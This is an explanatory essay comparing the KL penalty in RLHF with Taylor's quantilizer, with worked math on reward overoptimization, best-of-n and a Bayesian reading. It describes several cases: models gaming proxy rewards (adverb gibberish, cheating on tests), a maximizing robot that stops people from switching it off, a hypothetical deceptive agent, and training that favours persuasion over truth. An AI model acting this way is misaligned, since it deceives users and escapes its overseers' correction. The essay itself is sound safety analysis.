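# Is the KL penalty in RLHF a form of mild optimization?

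## What a KL penalty and a quantilizer are

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers build a numerical score that predicts those judgements, then train the model to earn a high score. Most implementations add a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of a fixed earlier model. It is called a KL penalty because it measures the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory.

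A quantilizer is a design for an AI agent that, like RLHF with a KL penalty, optimizes a score while staying near a source of behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 as a safety measure for AI systems far more capable than those of the time. MIRI classed it under "mild optimization", the aim of building systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to an extreme.

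The two ideas look alike, and some people, mostly in forum comments, have concluded that the KL penalty is a softer form of quantilizer. If they are right, companies have been using a speculative idea from safety theory to train commercial chatbots for years.

### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a family of models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which could continue internet text but had no particular tendency to do what a user asked.

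About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result was the supervised fine-tuned model. Like any language model, it is a policy, meaning a probability distribution that gives every possible answer to a prompt some chance of appearing. This model later serves as the reference policy, the distribution that training must stay close to.

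Next the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair of answers the training minimizes

−log σ( r(better answer) − r(worse answer) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. A gap of zero is a coin toss, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

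The score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that only approximates what people want. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose judgements were not used in training, the models predicted their choices 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models had little room to improve. But the training comparisons came mostly from outputs of the supervised model, and the test covered similar outputs.

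Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. No human rates anything in this loop. The training maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(new policy, reference policy)

Here E[r] is the average proxy reward of the new policy's answers, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much reward the model must gain to justify one more unit of divergence. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. The objective for the final InstructGPT models also had a term that rewarded them for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same KL-penalized objective and the same reason for the penalty. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human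 Feedback*, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026.

### The divergence, worked by hand

For a new policy P and a reference policy Q, the definition is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio: how many times likelier an output is under the new policy than under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over the new policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

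Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference policy | New policy | Density ratio | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 |

The divergence is 0.30 · ln 0.5 + 0.30 · ln 1 + 0.40 · ln 4 = −0.208 + 0 + 0.555 = 0.347 nats. At this divergence, the average proxy reward rises from 0.6 to 1.5.

Whether the new policy is better than the original depends on β. At β = 1, its reward minus the KL penalty is 1.5 − 0.35 = 1.15, well above the original's 0.6. Always giving answer C would get a reward of 3, but the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so the score after the penalty would be only 0.70. The moderate shift therefore beats both extremes. At β = 0.1, always answering C scores 2.77 and the moderate shift scores 1.47. At β = 3, the moderate shift scores 0.46, which is worse than keeping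 the original policy.

KL divergence is not a true distance, because it depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the table changes the figure to 0.277. Lambert notes that the direction RLHF uses gives a large penalty when the new model puts a lot of probability where the reference model put little. The penalty would be infinite if the new model gave any probability to an answer that was impossible under the reference policy. Nobody computes the full sum for real text because there are far too many possible answers. Instead, the training code takes the answer the model has just written and compares, token by token, the log-probabilities that the two models assign to it.

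### Why a proxy fails under pressure

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran an experiment that shows what the KL penalty is for. They wanted a model that would continue passages from novels in a cheerful tone. In place of human judges, they trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative, and used its output as the reward. Then they trained a model on that reward with no KL penalty.

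The model learned to continue every passage with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for variety only produced more varied gibberish with the same score. With a KL penalty, the continuations were still recognizable as fiction, though rather cheerful.

The classifier had learned from reviews that people wrote, and those reviews didn't determine what score a long string of adverbs should get. The classifier was not broken, but training searched for the text that scored highest, and that was text of a kind the classifier had no evidence about.

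This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. We can write the proxy reward as true quality plus error. Searching for high reward then favours both good outputs and outputs with large positive errors. If error can increase more than quality can, error makes up a larger share of each further gain as the search intensifies.

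The decline can be gradual. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarization models against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimization produced summaries that labelers liked better. Past a certain point, labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Raising the proxy reward so far that true quality falls is called overoptimization.

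### What mild optimization was for

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI (2016), lists mild optimization as one of eight open problems in making very capable AI systems safe. It describes mild optimization as getting a system to pursue its goals "without trying too hard", so that it stops once it has done the job pretty well and doesn't spend further resources looking for the best possible score. In one example, a system is told to make only 1,000 paperclips. After making them, it uses every resource it can reach to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors were not faulty.

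Taylor gave a more everyday example in MIRI's 2017 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A robot's task is to put a sandwich in a room. Walking over and making one might succeed 99.9% of the time, and the main risk is that a person switches the robot off. A plan that also keeps people from interfering might succeed 99.9999% of the time, so a maximizer prefers it.

In the sandwich case, the goal is correct. The operators do want a sandwich, and all the harm comes from pursuing the last fraction of a percent. Mild optimization was thus a response to both errors in the goal and excessive pursuit of even a correct one, while Ouyang and colleagues justified the RLHF penalty only by errors in the reward model.

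Taylor and colleagues explained why the obvious remedy, satisficing, falls short. Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting any option that is good enough. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physics allows. A satisficer may adopt that plan because it meets the threshold. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that a satisficer able to modify itself could become a maximizer, because a maximizer also meets the threshold.

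The agenda also considered regularization, the standard machine-learning practice of adding a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. It reported no known attempts to regularize against excessive optimization, and explained that it was not yet clear how to measure optimization. Divergence from a reference policy is at least a candidate measure, which is partly why the comparison with RLHF is tempting.

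### The quantilizer

Taylor's quantilizer takes a reference policy, a proxy reward and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and, starting from the top, keeps actions until together they hold a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. It discards the rest, then picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. Each action wholly inside the cutoff ends up with its reference probability divided by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

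MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's article, suggests that the reference policy could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to perform them. The announcement describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Taylor's article gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose score ignores whether it causes a crash.

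Suppose a human trader is equally likely to choose any of ten trading plans, with expected profits of 1 to 10. Plan 10 earns the most because it crashes the market.

| q | Plans the agent may pick | Probability of each | Average profit | Chance of the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 0.1 | 5.5 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 6 to 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 9 and 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 only | 1 | 10 | 100% |

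At q = 1 the agent imitates the trader. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, and with only ten equally likely plans it is already one at q = 0.1. If the cutoff falls partway through a plan's probability, only the part above the cutoff is kept. At q = 0.25, for example, plans 10 and 9 each get a probability of 0.4 and plan 8 gets 0.2.

The last column looks alarming because this example assumes that one human trader in ten would crash the market, and nobody should trust such a distribution. If people would choose the crash one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it at most one time in ten thousand. Taylor's case for safety depends on this kind of upper limit. The limit also helps with the trouble with satisficing, because people rarely hand the work over to a maximizer, so a quantilizer would do so fairly rarely too, however well it would score.

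The result then depends on the reference policy. Taylor and colleagues called finding a suitable one the main problem with quantilizers, because the distribution must be safe to sample from at random and its top 1% must still probably solve the task. *Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That description seems at odds with the suggestion that developers have been building something very like it since 2019.

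Whether the KL penalty is a form of quantilization is really three questions. The first is whether the two are mathematically the same. Both methods shift a reference policy towards outputs with a higher proxy reward, but a quantilizer caps every density ratio, while the KL penalty penalizes the average of their logarithms. This difference may be minor or decisive. The second question is whether they offer the same safety. Different formulas can guard against the same failures, and a formula that protects well around a trusted human distribution can protect badly around a fine-tuned language model. The third is whether the people who put the penalty into RLHF took anything from Taylor or came to it through earlier work on dialogue systems, which already used KL penalties. Answering one question does not settle the others, because two groups can find the same mathematics independently, and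 an idea can lose its safety guarantee as it passes from one group to another.

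## The view that the penalty is quantilization under another name

A LessWrong commenter stated this view most plainly, in a thread about alignment ideas that the field had more or less abandoned. The thread listed quantilizers among them, and the commenter in effect disagreed, arguing that a KL penalty against a pretrained model is quantilization in a more elegant mathematical form, because developers take a distribution that they know to be reasonably safe and then optimize it by a bounded amount. On this account, the field arrived at quantilization by accident, because developers kept the penalty after seeing that outputs became incoherent without it.

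The part about mush is right. Ziegler and colleagues got strings of repeated adverbs when they trained without the penalty, and Lambert writes that overoptimized language models typically produce nonsense. "By accident" is less fair, because Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit how far the model optimizes a faulty score, whether or not they had quantilizers in mind.

Support for the claim that the two are the same comes mostly from forum comments like this one. Published work is more cautious. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies KL penalties at length but mentions quantilization in only one sentence, calling it "closely related". Another LessWrong commenter agreed that the two are similar but thought this was beside the point, because they saw a theorem about worst cases as the important part of Taylor's work.

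### One problem, two measures of distance

The case for the view is mostly mathematical. Both methods solve a problem of this form:

maximize E[r], subject to D(new policy, reference policy) ≤ limit

Here D is some measure of how far apart the two policies are. Everything else depends on which measure goes in that slot.

Suppose D is the largest density ratio and the limit is 1/q. The best policy raises the highest-scoring output to 1/q times its reference probability, then does the same for the next-highest, and so on until the probability runs out. This happens when the outputs covered so far hold a fraction q of the reference policy's probability, since q times 1/q is 1. All lower-scoring outputs get zero probability. The result is Taylor's quantilizer, including how it treats the output that straddles the cutoff. So a quantilizer is the best policy under the constraint that no output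 becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

Now let D be the KL divergence. There is no longer a ceiling on any single output, so the argument has to go differently. Consider moving a sliver of probability from output A to output B. The average reward changes in proportion to r(B) − r(A). The divergence changes in proportion to the difference between the logarithms of their density ratios. At the best policy no such move can help, so the two changes must balance for every pair of outputs:

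r(B) − r(A) = β · ( ln ratio(B) − ln ratio(A) )

This holds only if each density ratio is proportional to exp(r/β), which gives

P(y) = Q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where P is the new policy, Q is the reference policy and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for a given KL limit this solution is unique. The formula also has the shape of Bayes' rule, which is the starting point of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*.

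The same formula solves the RLHF objective, which penalizes divergence instead of limiting it. If another policy had a higher average reward at no greater divergence, it would also score higher after the penalty. Every β therefore corresponds to some KL limit.

In the three-answer example from the previous section, the reference probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rewards were 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1. Dividing by the total gives new probabilities of 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587. This policy averages a reward of 2.00 at a divergence of 0.77 nats, so it scores 1.23 after the penalty, compared with 1.15 for the moderate shift in the earlier table.

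A quantilizer's density ratio is a step: zero below the cutoff, 1/q above it. The KL solution's density ratio is a smooth curve that never reaches zero and keeps rising with the reward. A single family of measures connects the two. The Rényi divergences, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, have an order a that can be any positive number:

D_a = ln( E[ ratio^(a−1) ] ) / (a − 1)

with the average taken over the new policy's outputs. As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. As a grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For any order above 1, the best policy has a density ratio of zero below some cutoff c and proportional to (r − c)^(1/(a−1)) above it. At order 2 that is a straight line rising from the cutoff. At higher orders the line flattens into the quantilizer's step, and as the order falls towards 1 the cutoff drops away and the line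 bends into an exponential. When people call the KL penalty a softer quantilizer, this is the exact sense in which they are right.

### The two policies side by side

Suppose the reference policy's outputs have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average reward is 0.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks evenly from the outputs that score above 0.9, so its average reward is 0.95. Its density ratio to the reference policy is 10 for every output it might choose, so the KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.303 nats.

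For evenly spread rewards and small β, the KL solution has an average reward of approximately 1 − β, a largest density ratio of approximately 1/β and a divergence of approximately ln(1/β) − 1. Giving it the same divergence, ln 10, means that 1/β = 10e. So β is about 0.0368, the average reward is about 0.963 and the largest density ratio is about 27.2.

The table also includes best-of-26, which means drawing 26 outputs from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward.

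| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio | Chance of scoring below 0.9 | Chance of scoring above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.303 | 10 | 0% | 10% |
| KL solution, β = 0.0368 | 0.963 | 2.303 | 27.2 | 6.6% | 23.8% |
| Best-of-26 | 0.963 | 2.297 | 26 | 6.5% | 23.0% |

Researchers usually compare alignment methods by plotting average reward against KL divergence, as Yang and colleagues note. On such a plot, the quantilizer and the KL solution would be almost the same point. But the KL solution samples from the top 1% of outputs more than twice as often as the quantilizer, and about one time in fifteen it returns an output below the quantilizer's cutoff. The KL solution always gives more weight to the higher of two scores, while a quantilizer ignores differences in score above its cutoff.

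Similar results hold for any small q, not only 10%. If rewards are evenly spread, the quantilizer falls short of a perfect score by q/2 on average, and the KL solution at the same divergence falls short by q/e. The KL solution's largest density ratio is always about e times the quantilizer's.

The ranking reverses if the two policies must instead have the same largest density ratio. A KL solution with a maximum ratio of 10 averages 0.90, against the quantilizer's 0.95, although its divergence is only 1.3 nats. Each method does better than the other only under its own measure of distance. Which one is "milder" depends on whether the danger comes from the average departure or from the largest one.

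Yang and colleagues also prove that if a policy stays within a KL limit and its average reward is within some small gap of the best possible, its divergence from the KL solution is at most that gap divided by β. The bound is exact for the quantilizer because it uses the whole KL limit. Its gap is 0.0132, so its divergence is 0.0132/0.0368, or about 0.36 nats. The two policies therefore differ, though by much less than the 2.3 nats that separate either from the reference. For best-of-26, the divergence from the KL solution is less than 0.001 nats.

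### What happens when the rewards are uneven

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the outputs, while the exponential formula uses the sizes of the rewards. This difference is hard to see when the rewards are evenly spread.

The trader from the previous section has ten equally likely plans that earn 1 to 10, and the tenth crashes the market. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer picks plan 10 half the time, at a divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The KL solution with the same divergence has β = 0.67 and picks plan 10 about 77% of the time. If the crash earned 20 instead of 10, the ranking wouldn't change, so the quantilizer would still pick it half the time, while the KL solution with β still at 0.67 would pick it with near certainty.

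Part of that jump comes from using a penalty. If the developers had fixed the divergence at 1.61 nats and let β adjust, the chance of a crash could not have risen above about 86%, however profitable a crash became. A fixed β sets how much reward justifies each nat of divergence, so a large enough reward justifies many nats. A quantilizer's q is a limit chosen in advance that does not loosen as the reward grows. Penalties and limits are mathematically equivalent for one reward function at a time, so for the equivalence to hold in practice, someone has to keep β matched to the scale of the proxy reward.

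### Best-of-n as a link between them

Best-of-n limits both the density ratio, as quantilization does, and the KL divergence, which the RLHF penalty discourages. It can return a particular output only if that output is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's reference probability. The density ratio therefore never exceeds n, just as a quantilizer's never exceeds 1/q. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most ln n.

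If independent draws never tie in score, as when rewards are spread over a continuous range, the divergence is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 26 that is 3.258 − 0.962, or 2.297 nats, as in the table. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes that researchers often use this formula where it doesn't apply. If the reference policy has just two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, many draws are repeats. Best-of-26 then returns the better output almost every time, so the true divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 2.30. The error grows without limit as n increases.

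In the uniform example the formula is exact, and best-of-26 is nearly indistinguishable from the KL solution. To return an output with score r, best-of-26 has to draw it along with 25 lower-scoring outputs, so the density ratio is 26 · r^25. This equals 26 · exp(25 · ln r), and ln r is close to r − 1 when r is close to 1. Almost all the chosen outputs have scores in that range, so the ratio there is close to an exponential in r, as in the KL solution.

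*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives the conditions for a perfect match. The rewards must have a ceiling, and the chance of a reward below any given level must shrink exponentially with that level's distance below the ceiling. Evenly spread rewards don't meet the second condition, which is why the two rows of the table differ slightly.

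Yang and colleagues gave a more general reason to expect a match when outputs are long. They showed that if a model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum over tokens, best-of-n approaches the KL solution as outputs get longer, provided n grows as the exponential of the permitted divergence. In their example, with three possible symbols and outputs ten symbols long, best-of-3 produced nearly the same mix of symbols as the optimum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to outputs in which each token depends on the ones just before it, and showed that the difference per token goes to zero. They still assumed that the reward is a sum of local terms. A reward model that scores a whole answer at once may not satisfy this assumption, so these theorems make a close match plausible for real chatbots but don't guarantee it.

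Anyone who can run best-of-100 on a language model can also run a real quantilizer with a small change. Instead of returning the highest-scoring of the 100 outputs, it returns one of the top ten at random. The density ratio can't exceed 10, and if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.946, close to the ideal quantilizer's 0.95. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that treats a generative model as the reference distribution, argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for what it achieves, and that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model exactly to the extent that it is more capable.

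So best-of-n has a hard cap like a quantilizer and, under the right conditions, behaves like the KL solution, and supporters of the identity can reasonably cite it. But it averages less than a quantilizer with the same cap. In the uniform example, with the density ratio capped at 26, a quantilizer would average 0.981, compared with 0.963 for best-of-26. And the sampling procedure sets the cap for best-of-n, whereas the KL solution's largest ratio depends on the rewards. In the trader example, a single large reward was enough to push that ratio to its highest possible value.

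### Counting the bits of selection

Another argument that the penalty resembles quantilization relies on measuring optimization in bits. Choosing one of ten equally likely options takes log2(10) ≈ 3.32 bits, which is also the KL divergence of a 10% quantilizer. In general, a q-quantilizer's divergence is log2(1/q) bits.

According to an argument on the Alignment Forum, a quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that has only log2(1/q) bits to specify its strategy.

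One half of the argument shows that the optimizer can roughly match a quantilizer. Suppose a fixed pseudo-random generator produces a long list of strategies sampled from the reference policy. A fraction q of them belong to the top fraction q, so one should appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries. The optimizer can specify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes about log2(1/q) bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the list.

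The other half shows that the quantilizer can do at least as well as the optimizer. Suppose the best strategy the optimizer can specify takes k bits. If the reference policy generates strategies from random bits, it produces that strategy with probability at least roughly 2^−k. A quantilizer with q set to that lower bound must then pick this strategy or one that scores at least as well.

The equivalence holds only up to a constant number of bits. Each extra bit halves q, so a constant of ten bits changes q by a factor of about a thousand. The second half of the equivalence also holds only if the reference policy favours strategies with short descriptions. Human behaviour may not favour them, since a strategy can be easy to describe even if people almost never follow it.

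Still, the KL penalty and a quantilizer both restrict how much selection an optimizer can apply to a trusted distribution. The quantilizer has a fixed limit in bits, while the KL-penalized policy must gain a certain amount of reward for each additional bit. In the uniform example, that amount is β · ln 2, or about 0.025.

The person who made the argument meant it as a criticism. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so a design equivalent to such a restriction looked like a failure too. If the KL penalty is a quantilizer, the same objection applies to it.

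The size of the divergence also matters, because it adds up over the tokens of an answer. A model that diverges from its reference policy by 0.1 nats per token has diverged by 20 nats at the end of a 200-token answer. A quantilizer with that much divergence would have a q of about one in 485 million. Its density ratios would still be capped, but the cap would let it always give an answer that the reference policy gives only once in 485 million times.

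Ryan Carey, who has studied quantilization, raised a similar worry about language models trained without reinforcement learning. A model such as GPT-3 generates human-like text, so prompting it amounts to restricting human text to the part that begins with the prompt. The prompted model is then a kind of quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. That probability is tiny for most prompts, so Carey considered any guarantee very weak.

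### Why not every regularizer counts

If a KL penalty is mild optimization because it keeps a model near its starting point, then much of ordinary machine learning might qualify too. Engineers stop training early, take small steps and penalize large weights, and nobody thinks these habits solve an open problem in AI safety. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* expected that any method that raises the reward and controls the rate of change could work, as long as training changes the policy only a little, and that a well-tuned PPO might not need the KL term.

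The choice of measure does matter. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. A limit of 0.01 on the distance from the reference policy lets an optimizer move 1% of the total probability from low-scoring outputs to the single highest-scoring one. If that output crashes the market, the new policy can do it one time in a hundred, even if people would do it one time in a million or never. Cohen and colleagues conclude that total variation distance behaves much worse than KL divergence, and would do so even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

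KL divergence and a cap on the density ratio both rule out any output to which the reference policy gives zero probability. For outputs that are rare but possible, both depend on how many times likelier the output has become, whereas total variation depends only on the difference in probability. These similarities are real, and most regularizers don't share them. A penalty on large weights, for example, does not refer to the probabilities of outputs.

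Cohen and colleagues go further and say that a KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. This is true only if the permitted divergence is small enough. Raising the chance of a crash from one in a million to one in a hundred takes about 0.08 nats of divergence. A policy allowed 2.3 nats could easily do this. The 10% quantilizer has the same divergence, but it could not raise the chance above one in 100,000.

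The measure also has to compare the finished policy with a fixed reference. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a question posted on LessWrong, lists several ways in which training algorithms limit change. PPO is the most misleading of them because it clips a probability ratio, which resembles a quantilizer's cap, but that ratio compares the policy with a recent version of itself. If each update could make a token at most 20% likelier, fifty updates could still make it about 9,100 times likelier. Limits on single updates make training smoother, but they don't bound how far the final policy can move from the reference, so they can't support the claim that RLHF contains a quantilizer.

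The right formula does not by itself make the KL penalty mild optimization in Taylor's sense. The penalty would also need a reference policy that people have some independent reason to trust, and a limit tight enough to rule out some reward the optimizer could otherwise have had. If β is close to zero, the penalty barely restrains the optimizer, and the same is true of a quantilizer whose q is close to zero. A KL penalty towards a network with random weights satisfies every equation in this section but offers no protection.

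InstructGPT arguably has the first of these, because its reference policy imitated people, as MIRI had suggested a quantilizer's could. The second has to be measured, because the formulas describe the best policy for a given β, and a trained model may fall well short of it.

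## The view that the penalty performs Bayesian updating

The exponential formula looks like Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the resemblance literally. It treats the reference policy as a prior, the reward as evidence, and training as computing a posterior, which is the prior revised using that evidence. The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning, even though developers use it to fine-tune models.

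### Collapse onto the best output

Without a penalty, the training objective is the average reward. The policy that maximizes it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or divides it among outputs that tie for first. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search worked perfectly, because giving any probability to the second-best answer would lower the average reward.

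The forum version of their argument illustrates this with an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. A model earned a reward of 1 if its text contained the word "Paris" and 0 if it didn't. Countless ordinary sentences contain the word, and a second mention earns nothing extra, but the trained model lost most of its variety and mentioned Paris as often as it could. This result doesn't strictly follow from the theorem, because every text that mentions Paris earns the same reward. A varied policy would have scored just as well, but nothing in the objective kept the policy varied during training.

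### The objective as a distance to a posterior

Write P for the new policy, Q for the reference policy and P\* for the exponential solution, Q · exp(r/β) / Z. Then

E[r] − β · KL(P, Q)
= −β · E[ ln P − ln Q − r/β ]
= −β · E[ ln( P / (Z · P\*) ) ]
= −β · KL(P, P\*) + β · ln Z

with every average taken over the new policy's outputs. The last term doesn't depend on P, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from P\*. Statisticians call this variational inference: approximating a posterior by searching for the closest distribution that a model can represent.

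The three-answer example from earlier sections confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the best policy's score is β · ln Z = 1.23. The moderate shift scores 0.08 lower, which equals its divergence from P\*.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as separating the choice of which distribution the model should have from the later choice of how to sample from it. One way to sample from it is to train the model. Another is to leave the reference policy unchanged and filter its outputs, accepting each draw with a probability proportional to exp(r/β).

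### What the evidence is

exp(r/β) can be a probability only if the reward r is never positive. If rewards have an upper bound, subtracting it from every reward makes them all zero or negative without changing the policy. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1, the posterior is the reference policy's conditional distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

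An RLHF reward model is trained on comparisons, so a gap of 1 between two scores is naturally read as odds of 2.72 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. At β = 1, the new policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by 2.72. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.72 to the tenth power, or about 22,000, as if ten people had independently made the same choice. A commenter on the work of Hubinger and colleagues, discussed below, suspected that real penalties are so weak that training resembles an update on fifty copies of each example, which would correspond to β = 0.02. Copying a judgement adds no evidence, so the Bayesian argument justifies the form of the penalty but not every value of β.

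Evidence can also be a yes or no. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The posterior assigns zero probability to texts with curse words and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. If the evidence is instead that an output falls in the top fraction q by proxy reward, the posterior is Taylor's quantilizer.

Both policies can be sampled by filtering draws from the base policy. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps only the draws above the cutoff, so it needs ten draws on average to get one it keeps. The KL solution always keeps the best possible draw, and keeps others with a probability that falls exponentially as their score drops. In the earlier example with evenly spread rewards, it needs about 27 draws on average. These averages are also the two policies' largest density ratios relative to the base policy, because conditioning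 on evidence with prior probability Z can't multiply the probability of anything by more than 1/Z.

When the reward is pass or fail, most of this difference disappears. Suppose a reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and a correct answer earns 1. At β = 0.1 the KL solution fails only 0.04% of the time, and however small β gets, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was. The KL solution is therefore nearly a quantilizer, differing only in its small chance of failure. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of models that cheat on such tests, uses this ideal policy as its baseline and points out that answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. Conditioning on a pass therefore doesn't change the share of passing answers to any one problem that were obtained by cheating.

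### Reading a chatbot as a conditioned predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes up the Bayesian reading as part of a safety proposal. It treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of what someone would observe in the world, given some information. Users could have the model predict what a capable human researcher would write, and never what a powerful AI would write. Prompts can state some of the conditions for these predictions, and RLHF might supply others that are hard to spell out in a prompt, such as "some text that meets these criteria". The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is the claim that RLHF does this and doesn't turn the predictor into something like an agent. If the hypothesis is false for some model, none of the proposal's methods for keeping a predictor safe apply to that model.

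In *Interactions with other approaches*, part of the same work, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the theorem held in practice. They have two main reservations. First, the theorem describes a converged model, and real training stops earlier. Second, they don't believe the theorem covers the practice of some developers, who leave out the explicit penalty and stop training at a chosen divergence, although they suspect the practical difference is small.

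The other reservation would remain even if training converged. A reward for having a cat in the camera frame corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for helpfulness could teach the model "this is a very helpful AI", "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "the following text is helpful", all of which would score well. The formula fixes the probabilities of outputs that the reward model has scored, but it doesn't determine which idea the network will use on new inputs, and the proposal's safety depends on that. Hubinger and colleagues recommend rewards based on the logarithm of a human probability estimate, or at least bounded rewards, since a bound limits the size of the update.

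Conditioning on a very improbable event is also dangerous because the predictor may assign a high probability to a deceptive agent having arranged it. Bayes' rule limits this risk in the same way that q limits a quantilizer. If the reference policy gives such an agent a probability of one in a million, conditioning on evidence with a probability of one in ten thousand can raise it to at most 1%. If the evidence also has a probability of one in a million, there is no limit.

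### Whether training reaches the posterior

A model that matched P\* would keep much of the reference policy's variety. Hubinger and colleagues note that models trained with RL often settle on one successful kind of answer and neglect equally good alternatives, which shouldn't happen at the theorem's limit.

The direction of the divergence helps to explain this. KL(P, P\*) is an average over the new policy's own outputs, so it rises little when the policy never gives some good answer. For the problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, suppose that two styles of solution are equally common, and that the network can reach 98% accuracy using both or 99% using only one. The one-style policy's divergence from the reference is larger by about 0.75 nats. At β = 0.01 this adds 0.0075 to the penalty, while the extra accuracy adds 0.01 to the reward, so training drops one style of correct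 answer to gain one percentage point of accuracy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this mechanism as the cause of collapse when a model can't represent its target exactly. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) also attributes collapse to the direction of the divergence, and instead trains models explicitly towards the reference policy filtered for correct answers.

A model that can't represent the posterior may also lose truthfulness, which is more important than variety. In the discussion of Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), Sam Marks described a model that divides its effort among three components. One makes text both true and persuasive, one makes it only true, and one makes it only persuasive. The reward measures persuasiveness. Filtering the model's outputs for persuasiveness also selects truer ones,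 because the first component contributes to both. But if the third component is the most persuasive, reinforcement learning shifts all the effort to it, and none goes to making text true.

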